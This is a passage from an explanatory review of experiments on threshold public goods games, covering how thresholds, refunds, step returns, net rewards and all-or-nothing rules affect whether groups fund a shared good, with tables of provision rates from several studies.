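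Cadsby and Maynes set out to separate them. They ran 45 sessions, each with a new group of ten students from York University or the University of Guelph in Canada. After each round they posted the group's total but not individual contributions. The threshold was 25 tokens in ten sessions, 50 in 28 and 75 in only seven.

Three net rewards appear at all three thresholds in the sessions where players could give any amount and got no refund. Sorting those sessions by net reward gives the number of rounds in which groups reached the threshold:

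| Net reward | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 of 39 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 25 |
| 15 | 16 of 25 | 13 of 64 | 0 of 25 |
| 25 | 13 of 25 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 25 |

When the net reward was 2.5, nearly every round failed, whatever the threshold. When the reward was 15 or 25, groups with a threshold of 25 succeeded in more than half of their rounds, and groups with higher thresholds succeeded much less often. The threshold seems to matter only when the reward is large enough for some groups to succeed.

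Each cell contains only one to three groups, though, and groups under the same rules could behave very differently. With a threshold of 50 and a net reward of 25, one group succeeded 11 times in 25 rounds and another succeeded once. In the second group, one player never gave anything and another gave an average of 0.36 tokens. The other eight could still have met the threshold by giving about 6.2 tokens each to receive 30, but they rarely did.

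At first, groups contributed more when the threshold was higher. When the net reward was 15, they contributed an average of about 27, 43 and 66 tokens over the first five rounds at thresholds of 25, 50 and 75. Only the first of these averages met its threshold. Many players gave less after losing what they had contributed. Contributions could collapse even after a group started to succeed. With a threshold of 75 and a reward of 32.5, one group averaged 76 tokens in rounds 6 to 10, but less than 4 in the last five rounds.

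Cadsby and Maynes ran regressions on all 22 sessions of this kind to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Groups had about 0.05 fewer successes in the last five rounds for each extra token on the threshold, and about 0.10 more for each extra token of net reward. At those rates, raising the threshold from 25 to 75 would mean 2.5 fewer successes in those five rounds, and each player's net reward would have to rise by about 25 tokens to offset that. Contributions also fell relative to the threshold as the threshold rose.

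These averages come from a small and uneven sample, and only three of the 22 groups faced a threshold of 75. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because it fits what Suleiman and Rapoport found with different groups and rewards, but its size is much less certain.

### How a refund changes the effect

Cadsby and Maynes also ran 11 sessions in which players could give any amount and had a refund. Average net rewards were broadly similar across the thresholds, so overall provision rates give a reasonable first comparison:

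| Threshold share | Rounds that succeeded, no refund | Rounds that succeeded, refund |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 of 153 (39%) | 26 of 64 (41%) |
| 50% | 58 of 289 (20%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| 75% | 6 of 75 (8%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The refund made almost no difference at the lowest threshold but a large difference at the other two, and the regressions show the same pattern in contributions. In the last five rounds, groups with a refund gave about 7 tokens more at a threshold of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave about 24 tokens more at a threshold of 50 and about 60 more at 75.

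In the last five rounds at the 75-token threshold, the three groups without a refund averaged 2, 4 and 31 tokens and never succeeded. The four groups with a refund averaged between 66 and 76 tokens and succeeded in 6 of their 20 rounds.

Cadsby and Maynes explain this by the risk of losing a contribution. A low threshold puts little money at risk, and members of a group that can reach it without a refund have no reason to give more. When the threshold is high and there is no refund, a few people who give too little can cause the others to lose a lot, so the others stop giving. A refund doesn't stop people from trying to pay less than their share, but the others can keep contributing without fear of losing their money.

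It can also leave a group just short. One group with a threshold of 75, a reward of 10 and a refund averaged 73.8 tokens in the last five rounds, 1.2 below the threshold, and failed in all five. By the formula for stuck groups, a gap below about 2.8 tokens is too small to be stable here, so at least one member would have gained by covering it. But members had to decide before seeing the total, and each may have hoped that someone else would make up the difference.

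Cadsby and Maynes conclude that raising the threshold makes success harder without a refund but not with one. The contribution data support this well, since contributions with a refund stayed close to the threshold at all three levels. The evidence on success is weaker, because the provision rate with a refund still fell from 41% to 24%, and eleven sessions are too few to rule out a real decline. Their direct test of whether a refund weakens the threshold's effect was significant at the 5% level for contributions but only at the 10% level for the number of successes.

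### Giving any amount or all ten tokens

At the threshold of 50, Cadsby and Maynes also ran 12 all-or-nothing sessions, where exactly five of the ten players had to give everything. These can be compared with the any-amount sessions that offered the same rewards:

| Rule | Rewards compared | Any amount | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 11 to 40 | 58 of 239 (24%) | 25 of 189 (13%) |
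| Refund | 11 to 30 | 31 of 75 (41%) | 22 of 75 (29%) |

In the regressions, letting people give any amount raised a group's contributions in the last five rounds by about 11 tokens and its number of successes by about 0.6. Suleiman and Rapoport also found that contributions rose when players weren't limited to giving all or nothing.

Cadsby and Maynes think people did better because they could aim for an equal split, and players' choices give this some support. In the sessions where contributions ended up closer to the threshold than to zero, 45% of players gave exactly an equal share in the first round, and 68% gave that or close to it, such as 4 to 6 tokens when the equal share was 5. By the last five rounds these figures had fallen to 24% and 45%, as players adjusted to what the rest of the group was giving. No group ever had all ten players give exactly an equal share.

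But the rules also differ in how much contributors can gain and lose. With a reward of 11 tokens, a player who gives an equal share of 5 gains 6 if the group succeeds. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a contributor must give all 10, and so gains only 1 and risks twice as much. Some of the difference in success may therefore come from contributors' lower gains and higher risk rather than from the lack of an equal split.

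The one session with a reward of 85 suggests that a large enough reward can make up for the lack of an equal split. Players had to give all their tokens or none, with no refund if the group fell short, yet they reached the threshold in 23 of 25 rounds. However, they gave an average of 61 tokens per round, wasting about 11.

### Do net rewards explain the disagreement?

Cadsby and Maynes argue that the results of both experiments depend on how the net reward changed as the threshold rose. In Suleiman and Rapoport's experiment, the net reward fell, and both changes made success harder. In the experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, the net reward rose. Without a refund, the benefit of the higher net reward offset the harm from the higher threshold. With a refund, the higher threshold did no harm, so provision improved.

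Their own estimates allow a rough check. To compare the experiments, scale each one to an endowment of 10 tokens per player and assume that the players in the 1989 experiment had 62 tokens each. Then apply the estimates for games without a refund, 0.05 fewer successes for each percentage point of threshold share and 0.10 more for each token of net reward:

| Experiment | Threshold share | Scaled net reward | Effect of the threshold, per five rounds | Effect of the net reward, per five rounds |
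|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleiman and Rapoport | 40% to 80% | 16 to 12 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker | 44% to 100% | 0.9 to 2.0 | −2.8 | +0.1 |

The estimates fit the results from Suleiman and Rapoport's groups surprisingly well. They imply 2.4 fewer successes in every five rounds, and the provision rate fell from 85% to 39%, which is 2.3 fewer successes in every five. Most of the predicted decline comes from the threshold, and a small part comes from the lower net reward.

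The explanation doesn't seem to work for the 1989 experiment, because the extra net reward is far too small to cancel the effect of raising the provision point from 44% to 100% of the group's tokens. A simpler explanation is that contributing was a poor deal at every provision point. Even the highest net reward was only 2 tokens on this scale, and nearly all of Cadsby and Maynes's groups with a net reward of 2.5 and no refund failed, whatever the threshold. When groups already fail almost every time, raising the provision point can't make them fail much more often.

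Each of the four players had 62 tokens. To reach a threshold of 216 tokens, all four had to contribute, because three could raise at most 186. To reach 248, they all had to give everything, so nobody could free-ride, and with a refund nobody could lose by contributing. This would explain why refunds helped most at 248. A small rise in the net reward doesn't explain the large improvement with refunds.

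The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in group size and in what happened to excess contributions. It still suggests that the 1989 results don't contradict the others. A high threshold can be especially hard to reach without a refund and much easier with one, particularly when reaching it takes nearly everything the group's members have.

### Two thresholds in the same game

Some projects have a basic version and a better one that costs more. Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, tested a game with two such thresholds on 3,371 people. Two players had 10 units each. If they gave at least 12 in total, 60% of what they had, each received 10. If they gave at least 16, or 80%, each received 15 instead. They got no refund if they gave less than 12, and neither player could reach either threshold alone.

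Here is what a player earns from four possible contributions, depending on what the partner gives:

| Player gives | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 4 | Partner gives 6 | Partner gives 8 | Partner gives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the players split the lower threshold equally, each gives 6 units and earns 14. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player could give 4 more to bring the total to 16, receive 5 more and end with 15. No other division of 12 units is an equilibrium either, because at least one player will have given 6 or less and still have 4 to spare. Any division of 16 units is an equilibrium, because a player who gave less would miss the higher threshold, and dropping the total to 12 would save that player 4 units but lose 5. Giving nothing is also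 an equilibrium, because neither player can reach 12 alone.

Each person played six rounds, each with a different partner from their own society. They made all their decisions without feedback, and the researchers matched them with partners afterwards to work out the payments. In each round, people also guessed what their partner would give and could earn 5 units for a correct guess.

On average, participants gave 6.2 units and expected their partner to give 6.0. Both figures are close to an equal share of the lower threshold (6 units) and well below an equal share of the higher one (8 units). Average contributions by society ranged from 5.7 units in Japan to 6.7 in Türkiye, and were below 6 in Japan, Lebanon and the Turkish Cypriot community. These averages don't determine how often pairs reached either threshold, because partners could give unequal amounts and still reach it, for example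 by giving 8 and 4 to make 12 instead of 6 each.

The average guess suggests that many people could have earned more by giving more. Someone who was sure their partner would give 6 should have given all 10. But this would have raised their own earnings only from 14 to 15, while raising their partner's from 14 to 19. A person who cared at all about fairness might well have preferred to give 6.

Jin and colleagues also found that people contributed more in societies where participants believed honour, including defending a family's reputation, was more widely valued. People in these societies were also more likely to give exactly 8 units, but no more likely to give exactly 6.

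All of these participants faced both thresholds, so the experiment can't show whether adding the higher one helped. *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods* reports a two-player experiment that compared one provision level with two. The second level was too expensive for players to reach in a standard equilibrium. Adding it increased contributions, but players didn't provide the good more successfully, and they earned less.

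## How much the good is worth compared with its cost

Cadsby and Maynes compared thresholds at the same net reward, so a player who gave an equal share made the same profit at each threshold. But the same profit is a smaller return on a larger contribution. If a project costs each member of a group $5 and pays each of them $10, everyone gains $5, a return of 100%. If it costs each member $50 and pays $55, everyone still gains $5, but the return is only 10%.

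The step return captures this difference. Dividing the group's total reward by the provision point is the same as dividing one player's reward by an equal share of the cost:

Step return = (N × R) / T = R / (T/N)

The first project has a step return of 2 and the second has a step return of 1.1. Since R equals T/N times the step return, subtracting an equal share of the cost gives the relation between the two measures:

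Net reward = (T/N) × (step return − 1)

An equal share is also s × E, so the net reward equals s × E × (step return − 1). If endowments stay the same, any two of the threshold share, the step return and the net reward determine the third. An experimenter can therefore change just one of them only by also changing the players' endowments.

### What equilibrium theory leaves open

In a threshold equilibrium nobody gives more than the reward, so the most a group can raise is N × R. That covers the threshold only if the step return is at least 1. With ten players and a threshold of 50, a reward of 5 gives a step return of exactly 1. Everyone would have to pay 5 to receive 5, so nobody would gain. At any higher reward, an equal split is stable and profitable, whether the step return is 1.1 or 10.

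A higher reward adds equilibria. With a reward of 5.5, all ten players have to give something, because nine can raise at most 49.5. With a reward of 7.5, three can free-ride, and with a reward of 10, five can. So a more valuable good gives the players more ways to disagree about who should pay. Without a refund, everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium, however large the reward. With a refund, the group should succeed at every step return above 1, according to Bagnoli and Lipman's argument.

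Cadsby and Maynes therefore took it as their null hypothesis that the size of the reward would make no difference. To predict that a higher step return helps, we need some account of how people choose between equilibria. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, offers a simple one for games without a full refund. Each player considers only two options, giving an equal share or giving nothing, and the group succeeds only if everyone gives. If there is no refund at all, giving pays when a player thinks that each of the others will give with a probability above:

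(1 / step return)^(1/(N − 1))

For ten players, this is 0.93 at a step return of 2 and 0.79 at a step return of 8. Feige estimates the provision rate as one minus this number, which measures the range of beliefs that would lead a player to give. This gives 7% and 21%. The 21% estimate is much too low for Cadsby and Maynes's groups, who succeeded in 49 of 89 rounds (55%) with a step return of 8, no refund and the freedom to give any amount. In the real game, some players can make up for others who give too little. Feige presents the model as a guide to which changes should help, not as a way to calculate provision rates.

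### Low, medium and high step returns

People in linear public goods games give more when the marginal per capita return is higher. Croson and Marks tested whether the step return has a similar effect in threshold games. Their groups had five players with 55 tokens each, a threshold of 125, a full refund and 25 rounds. Only the reward differed, and four groups played at each level. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, list the provision rates:

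| Reward | Step return | Net reward | Provision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 5 | 33% |
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 59% |
| 75 | 3 | 50 | 63% |

Contributions rose with the step return. Provision rose too, but nearly all of the improvement came between 1.2 and 2.

At a step return of 1.2, no player can free-ride in equilibrium, since the other four would have to pay more than the good is worth to them. The payoffs suggest why the groups were still unsuccessful. The good is worth 30 tokens to each player and an equal share is 25, for a profit of 5. A player who gives 20 doubles that profit if somebody else covers the missing 5, but the person who covers it pays 30 and gains nothing. If the good were worth 75 to each player, someone who paid 30 would still gain 45, so the others could much more easily tolerate one player giving slightly less than an equal share.

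We can't tell from the experiment which measure matters, because the net reward rose along with the step return. With the same threshold and number of players, changing one changes the other.

### What else changes when the net reward is constant

The same relation makes it hard to compare results across thresholds. In Cadsby and Maynes's games with a net reward of 2.5, the step return falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 as the threshold rises from 25 to 50 to 75. If groups do worse at the higher thresholds, the cause could be the larger contributions required or the lower return on them.

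At a constant net reward of 25, the provision rate fell from 52% at the lowest threshold to 16% at the highest. This decline disappears when the sessions are compared at about the same step return instead. Groups with no refund who could give any amount, and whose step return was between 4 and 4.4, succeeded in 12% of rounds at a threshold of 25, 20% at 50 and 16% at 75, although each of these figures comes from only one to three groups.

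The step return may also explain why the two earlier experiments on raising the threshold seemed to disagree. In Suleiman and Rapoport's experiment, the step return fell from 5 to 3.3 and then 2.5 as the threshold rose, and provision fell too. In Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's experiment, the step return was 1.2 at all three thresholds, and without a refund, raising the threshold made little difference in the later rounds. The step return fits these results better than net rewards do, though Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's groups may have been likely to fail anyway because their return was so low.

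Keeping the step return constant also creates a problem, because the net reward then rises with the threshold. In the re-sorted sessions, it rose from 8.5 at the lowest threshold to 25 at the highest. The higher threshold may have harmed the groups, with the larger profit making up for it.

### The 2008 collaboration

The four researchers behind the two measures tested them together. Cadsby, Croson and colleagues (2008), in *Step return versus net reward*, describe their study as an adversarial collaboration, meaning that researchers with competing views run a joint experiment. They used groups of five with 55 tokens each, a full refund and 25 rounds, and four groups played each version. Here are the provision rates, which Alberti and Cartwright report:

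| Threshold | Threshold share | Reward | Step return | Net reward | Provision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 24% | 38 | 2.9 | 25 | 79% |
| 125 | 45% | 50 | 2 | 25 | 44% |
| 220 | 80% | 69 | 1.6 | 25 | 30% |
| 65 | 24% | 26 | 2 | 13 | 54% |
| 220 | 80% | 88 | 2 | 44 | 54% |

In the first three rows the net reward is 25, and provision falls sharply as the step return falls. In the second, fourth and fifth rows the step return is 2, and provision shows no clear trend as the net reward ranges from 13 to 44. The step return would therefore predict the provision rate much better than the net reward would. Feige reads the study the same way, at least for the average over all rounds.

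The net reward still seemed to matter, but its effect changed with experience. According to Alberti and Cartwright, groups with a higher net reward did worse at first and better later. In this design, a higher net reward at the same step return also meant a higher threshold, so people had to coordinate larger sums before they knew anything about one another. This could explain the poor start.

The study didn't settle whether a high threshold is harmful in itself. In the first three rows, the threshold rises as the step return falls. In the other comparison, a higher net reward may have helped while a higher threshold hurt, so that the two effects cancelled out. Because all the players had 55 tokens, the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

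### Changing only the endowment

Alberti and Cartwright could separate them by varying how many tokens people had. Their groups of five always had a full refund, a threshold of 125 and a reward of 50 per person, so the step return was always 2 and the net reward always 25. They ran each version with four or five groups.

| Endowment | Threshold share | Provision rate, all 25 rounds | Provision rate, last five rounds |
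|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 36% | 60% | 72% |
| 55 | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| 30 | 83% | 65% | 72% |

The groups that had to give 83% of their tokens did at least as well as the others. The middle groups did worst, although the difference was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level, even in the last five rounds.

Groups contributed an average of about 124 or 125 tokens in all three versions, so the middle groups weren't less generous. Their totals varied more, falling an average of 15 tokens above or below the threshold, compared with 6 tokens in the groups with the smallest endowments. In the first round, 60% of the players in the middle groups gave an equal share of 25, but that proportion soon fell. The middle version was also the only one in which many people gave nothing.

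With 30 tokens each, four players can't raise 125, so everyone knows they have to give something. Alberti and Cartwright suggest that players with 55 tokens had both the opportunity to free-ride and a strong incentive to. With 70 tokens each, they still had the opportunity, but the saving was small compared with what they owned.

They also ran two versions with 55 tokens each and a step return of 2, but with thresholds of 50 and 250. These fit alongside the 2008 results at the same endowment and step return:

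| Threshold | Threshold share | Net reward | Provision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 10 | 70% |
| 65 | 24% | 13 | 54% |
| 125 | 45% | 25 | 44% and 50% |
| 220 | 80% | 44 | 54% |
| 250 | 91% | 50 | 71% |

Both experiments had their lowest provision rate at a threshold of 125, but neither shows provision falling steadily as the threshold rises. So when people have a refund, the step return explains the drop from 79% to 30% in the 2008 study better than the threshold does.

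All of this evidence comes from games with refunds. Feige describes an experiment by Cartwright and Stepanova that varied endowments and gave no refunds. Groups in that experiment succeeded less often when the threshold was a larger share of their endowments. So a high threshold probably makes success harder when people can lose their contributions, but some of the decline in the earlier experiments may have come from the falling step return.

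### What pooled results can and can't tell us

Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, put the typical provision rate at 40% to 60%, even among people with experience of the game. That is about right for one popular design, with five players, 55 tokens each, a threshold of 125, a reward of 50 and a full refund. Their 2010 paper lists rates of 44% to 63% for this design, drawn from four earlier papers and their own results. But across all the listed experiments with refunds, the rate ranges from 10% to 86%. A fundraiser whose donors stand to gain much more or much less than they pay shouldn't expect the typical rate to apply.

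In the repeated design, experiments with the same payoffs also differed by 19 percentage points, whether by chance or because of differences between laboratories. Croson and Marks's difference of 4 points between step returns of 2 and 3 is therefore too small to mean much, but the 33% they found at a step return of 1.2 is well below any result in the repeated design.

Croson and Marks also pooled earlier threshold experiments in a regression to estimate the effect of each feature. Feige compares their estimates with experiments that varied one feature directly:

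| Feature | Croson and Marks's regression | Direct comparisons in Feige's review |
|---|---|---|
| Higher step return | More success | More success in 7 of 8 studies |
| Refund | More success | More success in 6 of 6, tentatively in 2 of them |
| All-or-nothing contributions | Less success | No systematic comparison |
| Larger group | Less success | Mixed results in 3 studies |
| Discussion or messages beforehand | More success | Mixed results in 3 studies |
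| Higher threshold share | Less success, not significant | Less success in 4 of 5 studies, U-shaped in 1 |
| Rebate of excess | More success, not significant | No clear effect in 1 study |
| Identical players | More success, not significant | Mixed results |

The step return and the refund have the most consistent support. The estimate for discussion comes from very little data, because only two versions of the game in the regression let people talk face to face, and both came from a 1983 experiment by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes.

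The weak estimate for the threshold share may come from combining games with and without a full refund. Feige argues that researchers should study the two kinds separately and suggests that a clearer threshold effect might appear in games without a full refund.

Another reason group size is hard to interpret is that the step return rises when more people share a good and the threshold stays the same, because N × R grows while T doesn't. Offerman and colleagues found that groups of seven did better than groups of five, but both had the same threshold. When Feltovich and Grossman held the step return constant in groups of two to fifteen, the larger groups did worse.

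Alberti and Cartwright ran their own regressions on the earlier experiments with refunds. After controlling for group size and endowments relative to the threshold, they estimated that raising the step return by 1 adds about 6.6 percentage points to the provision rate. When they also controlled for the net reward and the tokens players would have left after contributing an equal share, the estimate fell to 2.9 points and could easily have been due to chance.

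Some of this instability probably comes from the units. Cadsby and Maynes gave people 10 tokens each, while most of the other experiments gave them 55. A net reward of 25 is two and a half times the first endowment and less than half the second, but it has the same value in the regression. Nearly all the groups of ten also came from Cadsby and Maynes, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of group size from other features of their sessions.

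A higher step return does not always make groups more likely to reach the threshold. In an experiment by Czap and colleagues, contributors got half their money back if the group fell short. The researchers raised the threshold, and raised the reward enough to increase the step return. People contributed more, as they had in Croson and Marks's experiment, but groups reached the higher threshold less often.

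## Refunds when the target is missed

Cadsby and Maynes's groups did better with a refund when the threshold was high. In the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, however, groups promised a refund did no better than groups playing the standard game without one. The results are easier to reconcile if we separate two reasons for not contributing, which researchers call fear and greed. People may fear losing their money because too few others will give, or they may hope that enough others will give without them.

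### Fear and greed in a single decision

Dawes and colleagues' game had seven players with $5 each, who decided once whether to give all of it or nothing. If enough of them gave, all seven received $10. The experimenters compared the standard game with a money-back guarantee and with a fair-share rule, which makes everyone pay once enough people have given. Here is what a player ends up with after giving or keeping the $5:

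| How many of the other six give | Standard: give / keep | Money back: give / keep | Fair share: give / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few, even with this player | $0 / $5 | $5 / $5 | $0 / $5 |
| Exactly one short | $10 / $5 | $10 / $5 | $10 / $5 |
| Enough without this player | $10 / $15 | $10 / $15 | $10 / $10 |

In the top row, a contributor in the standard game loses $5, which gives people a reason to fear contributing. The guarantee removes that loss but not the incentive for greed in the bottom row, where someone who keeps the money finishes $5 ahead of someone who gives it. The fair-share rule removes that advantage but not the contributor's possible loss.

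In the standard game, 51% of people gave when the group needed three contributors, and 64% gave when it needed five. Across three replications, Dawes and colleagues found that the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly and the money-back guarantee did not.

They had expected the fair-share rule to do better, because people's confidence in a guarantee can undermine it. Suppose the group needs three contributors, and a player thinks that each of the other six will give with the same probability, independently of one another. The player's average gain from giving instead of keeping is then:

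| Chance that each other player gives | Standard | Money back | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$2.54 | +$0.73 | −$2.05 |
| 50% | −$2.66 | −$2.11 | +$0.63 |
| 80% | −$4.85 | −$4.84 | +$0.07 |

With the guarantee, giving pays only if the player puts that chance below about 34%. A player who expects the guarantee to persuade the others to give therefore has a reason to keep their own $5. Under the fair-share rule, giving pays only if the chance is above about 34%, so a player who becomes more confident that the others will give has no reason to stop giving.

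Dawes and colleagues analyzed what players expected of one another and found some support for this account, but they concluded that expectations couldn't explain everything and that people's motives must also matter. Behavior in the standard game supports that conclusion. With these payoffs and independent choices, a selfish player never gains by giving, however likely they think the others are to give, yet at least half of the players gave.

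The guarantee may also have been worth very little. In the game that needed three contributors, if each of the others had a 51% chance of giving, a contributor's group had about a 10% chance of falling short. A guarantee against losing $5 was then worth about 50 cents. In the game that needed five, with a 64% chance of giving, the group had a 37% chance of falling short, and the guarantee was worth about $1.87. Its low value could therefore explain a weak effect when the group needed three contributors, but is a less convincing explanation when it needed five.

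### One decision or many rounds

Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, had twelve groups of five play all-or-nothing games over many trials. Each group needed three contributors. One version of the game left both fear and greed as motives for not contributing, another removed fear, and a third removed greed. Both motives discouraged giving, and greed had the stronger effect.

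Both experiments therefore point to greed as the larger obstacle, but their results differ on whether removing fear alone has a noticeable effect. Cadsby and Maynes cite both as earlier evidence that refunds encourage contributions, but Dawes and colleagues did not conclude this from their own results.

Repetition may explain the disagreement better than the height of the threshold does. Over many rounds, some people stop giving after they lose their money, whereas people who decide only once can only imagine that loss. The height of the threshold probably isn't the reason, because Rapoport and Eshed-Levy's groups needed 60% of their members to give, which lies between the 43% and 71% that Dawes and colleagues required.

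Cadsby and Maynes's all-or-nothing sessions allow a check on this, because we can compare their early and late rounds. These groups had ten members and needed five contributors. At rewards of 11, 20 and 30 tokens, the average number of people who gave was:

| Rule | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No refund (six groups) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Refund (three groups) | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Groups with a refund had about one more contributor than groups without one at the start, and more than two more by the end. The gap widened because the refund prevented the decline that happened without it, so the number of contributors held steady. A one-round experiment would have measured only the smaller initial difference, which is easy to miss. Nine groups are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is what we would expect if repetition explains most of the disagreement.

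Other differences may have contributed. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy's groups seem to have played under all three rules, and comparing the same people under different rules makes a modest effect easier to detect. Who is in a group also matters more when the same people keep playing together. One member who never gives can cost the others their contributions round after round, and a refund limits that loss.

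### How a refund can invite low offers

When people can give any amount, a refund has a drawback. Players lose less if the target is missed, so they can more safely offer a little less than an equal share and hope that somebody else makes up the difference. Feige compares threshold games to bargaining over how to divide a pie, and a refund reduces what players lose if the bargaining fails.

Take the worked game again, with ten players, ten tokens each, a threshold of 50 and a reward of 7.5. Everyone gives whole tokens, and one player is choosing between 5 and 4:

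| The other nine give | No refund: earnings from 5 / from 4 | Refund: earnings from 5 / from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 45 | 5 / 6 | 10 / 10 |
| Exactly 45 | 12.5 / 6 | 12.5 / 10 |
| 46 or more | 12.5 / 13.5 | 12.5 / 13.5 |

If the others give less than 45, a player who gives a fifth token loses 1 without a refund and nothing with one. If they give exactly 45, the player gains 6.5 by giving it without a refund but only 2.5 with one, because a player who holds it back and causes the failure gets the other 4 tokens returned. So the refund makes giving the fifth token more attractive only if the probability that the group fails even with that token is more than four times the probability that the token decides the outcome.

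A refund gives people a reason to offer more when their group is likely to miss its target, but a reason to risk offering less when the group is close to it. Suppose the player is sure that the others will give at least 45 tokens. Without a refund, cutting back from 5 tokens to 4 raises the player's expected earnings only if the chance that the others give 46 or more is above 87%. With a refund, the chance only has to be above 71%.

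Cadsby and Maynes ran this exact game, along with versions that had higher rewards. These are the sessions in which players could give any amount towards a threshold of 50:

| Reward | Average total, no refund | Average total, refund | Rounds that succeeded, no refund | Rounds that succeeded, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 11.2 | 47.4 | 0 of 50 | 7 of 25 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 45.2 | 9 of 75 | 5 of 25 |
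| 20 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 13 of 64 | 11 of 25 |
| 30 | 38.4 | 50.4 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 25 |

With a refund, increasing the reward from 7.5 to 30 raised the average total by only 3 tokens but doubled the number of successes. The groups were already near the threshold, so a small increase took many of them over it.

At a reward of 7.5, the group with a refund contributed an average of 95% of what it needed but still failed in most rounds. The two groups without a refund never succeeded, and their members lost about 11 tokens per round between them. At every reward in the table, groups with a refund succeeded more often. Low offers seem to have limited the benefit of a refund but not eliminated it.

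### When the protection matters most

Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, concluded that a refund improves efficiency only when people's endowments are small relative to the threshold. They suggested this is because a refund can help only if contributions in many groups would otherwise fall towards zero.

*Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* (Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2021) compared those results with the predictions of a simple learning model. All the groups had five members, a threshold of 125 and a reward of 50. In the model, players start by contributing close to an equal share. After each round, they move a quarter of the way towards the contribution that would have been best for them in that round.

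| Endowment | Threshold share | Observed provision rate: refund / none | Predicted provision rate: refund / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 36% | 65% / 61% | 59% / 59% |
| 55 | 45% | 55% / 50% | 59% / 59% |
| 30 | 83% | 61% / 16% | 57% / 26% |

The refund made little difference in the two versions with larger endowments, but a very large difference in the version with 30 tokens each. The model reproduces this pattern and predicts that a refund starts to matter once endowments fall to about 40 tokens, a threshold share of about 63%, though Alberti and colleagues warn against treating that number as definitive.

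Their data on individual players show where the refund has its effect. This is how often people raised or lowered their contribution after three kinds of round:

| Result of the last round for a player who had given something | Refund: raised / lowered | No refund: raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Group fell short by a gap the player could have closed at a profit | 51% / 10% | 49% / 17% |
| Group fell short by more than that | 38% / 17% | 25% / 47% |
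| Group hit the threshold exactly | 16% / 11% | 6% / 3% |

After a near miss, people responded in much the same way whether or not they got a refund. But when the group missed the target by a lot, nearly half of those without a refund gave less the next time, compared with 17% of those who got one.

Without a refund, players could also get stuck contributing nothing. In 708 of 3,120 observations, a player had given nothing and couldn't have profited by making up the group's shortfall. In 90% of those cases, the player gave nothing again in the next round. With a refund, players were in that position in only 7 of 3,840 observations.

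The last row of the table is consistent with the idea that a refund encourages bargaining. A group that hits the threshold exactly is normally in equilibrium, but 27% of players with a refund changed their contribution after this happened, compared with 9% of those without. Some gave less, perhaps to see whether others would make up the difference. But others gave more, and the refund data include two versions of the game with other thresholds, so the evidence is only suggestive.

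Groups can collapse even at a low threshold if the return on contributions is poor. Cadsby and Maynes had three groups with a threshold of only 25% of their tokens and a reward of just 5. The two without a refund averaged 14 and 11 tokens, while the one with a refund averaged 23, just short of the 25 it needed. In Cartwright and Stepanova's games, where an equal share always returned twice the amount contributed, collapse happened mainly when endowments were small. Since a poor return can also lead to collapse, the risk of collapse is a better guide than endowment size to whether a refund will help.

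### When contributors take turns

The order of play also matters. Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, found that a full refund clearly improved efficiency when players contributed simultaneously, but did not clearly do so when they contributed in sequence. Under each refund rule, groups did better contributing in sequence than simultaneously.

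One possible reason is that taking turns already removes much of the fear of losing a contribution. Later players can see whether the target is within reach, and early contributors can expect them to close a gap when they would profit from doing so.

A refund can also make a low offer more tempting when players take turns. In the earlier example, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of Bob and Sally, neither of whom can spend more than 100. If Sally goes first and offers 75, and Bob is certain to match it, they gain 25 each. If she offers 60, Bob has to pay 90 for a gain of 10, and he may be annoyed enough to refuse. Sally gains 40 if he accepts. If he refuses, she loses 60 without a refund and nothing with one. Offering 60 is therefore better for her than offering 75 only if the probability that Bob accepts is above 85% without a refund, or above 62.5% with one.

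Both explanations fit what Coats and colleagues found. If taking turns leaves little fear for a refund to remove, the refund helps less, and if the refund encourages first movers to offer too little, it may do some harm.

### A refund in a game with linear returns

Some projects are useful even if they miss their funding target, but more useful if they reach it. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, a working paper from Williams College, tested refunds in a game that models such projects. Contributions produced a linear return, and groups that met the threshold received an additional, higher return. Almost all the groups met it. Average contributions were only weakly higher with an automatic refund than with no refund, and refunds that contributors could choose to take afterwards did relatively poorly.

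Jacobson and Spraggon also found that risk-averse people contributed less, but when a refund was possible, more risk-tolerant people reduced their contributions relative to the risk-averse. We would expect this if a refund reassures cautious people and encourages bolder ones to gamble on giving less. In a separate online survey experiment, people thought refunds were desirable from a donor's point of view, and that it went against accepted behavior for a donor to take advantage of a threshold, especially in a realistic charity setting.

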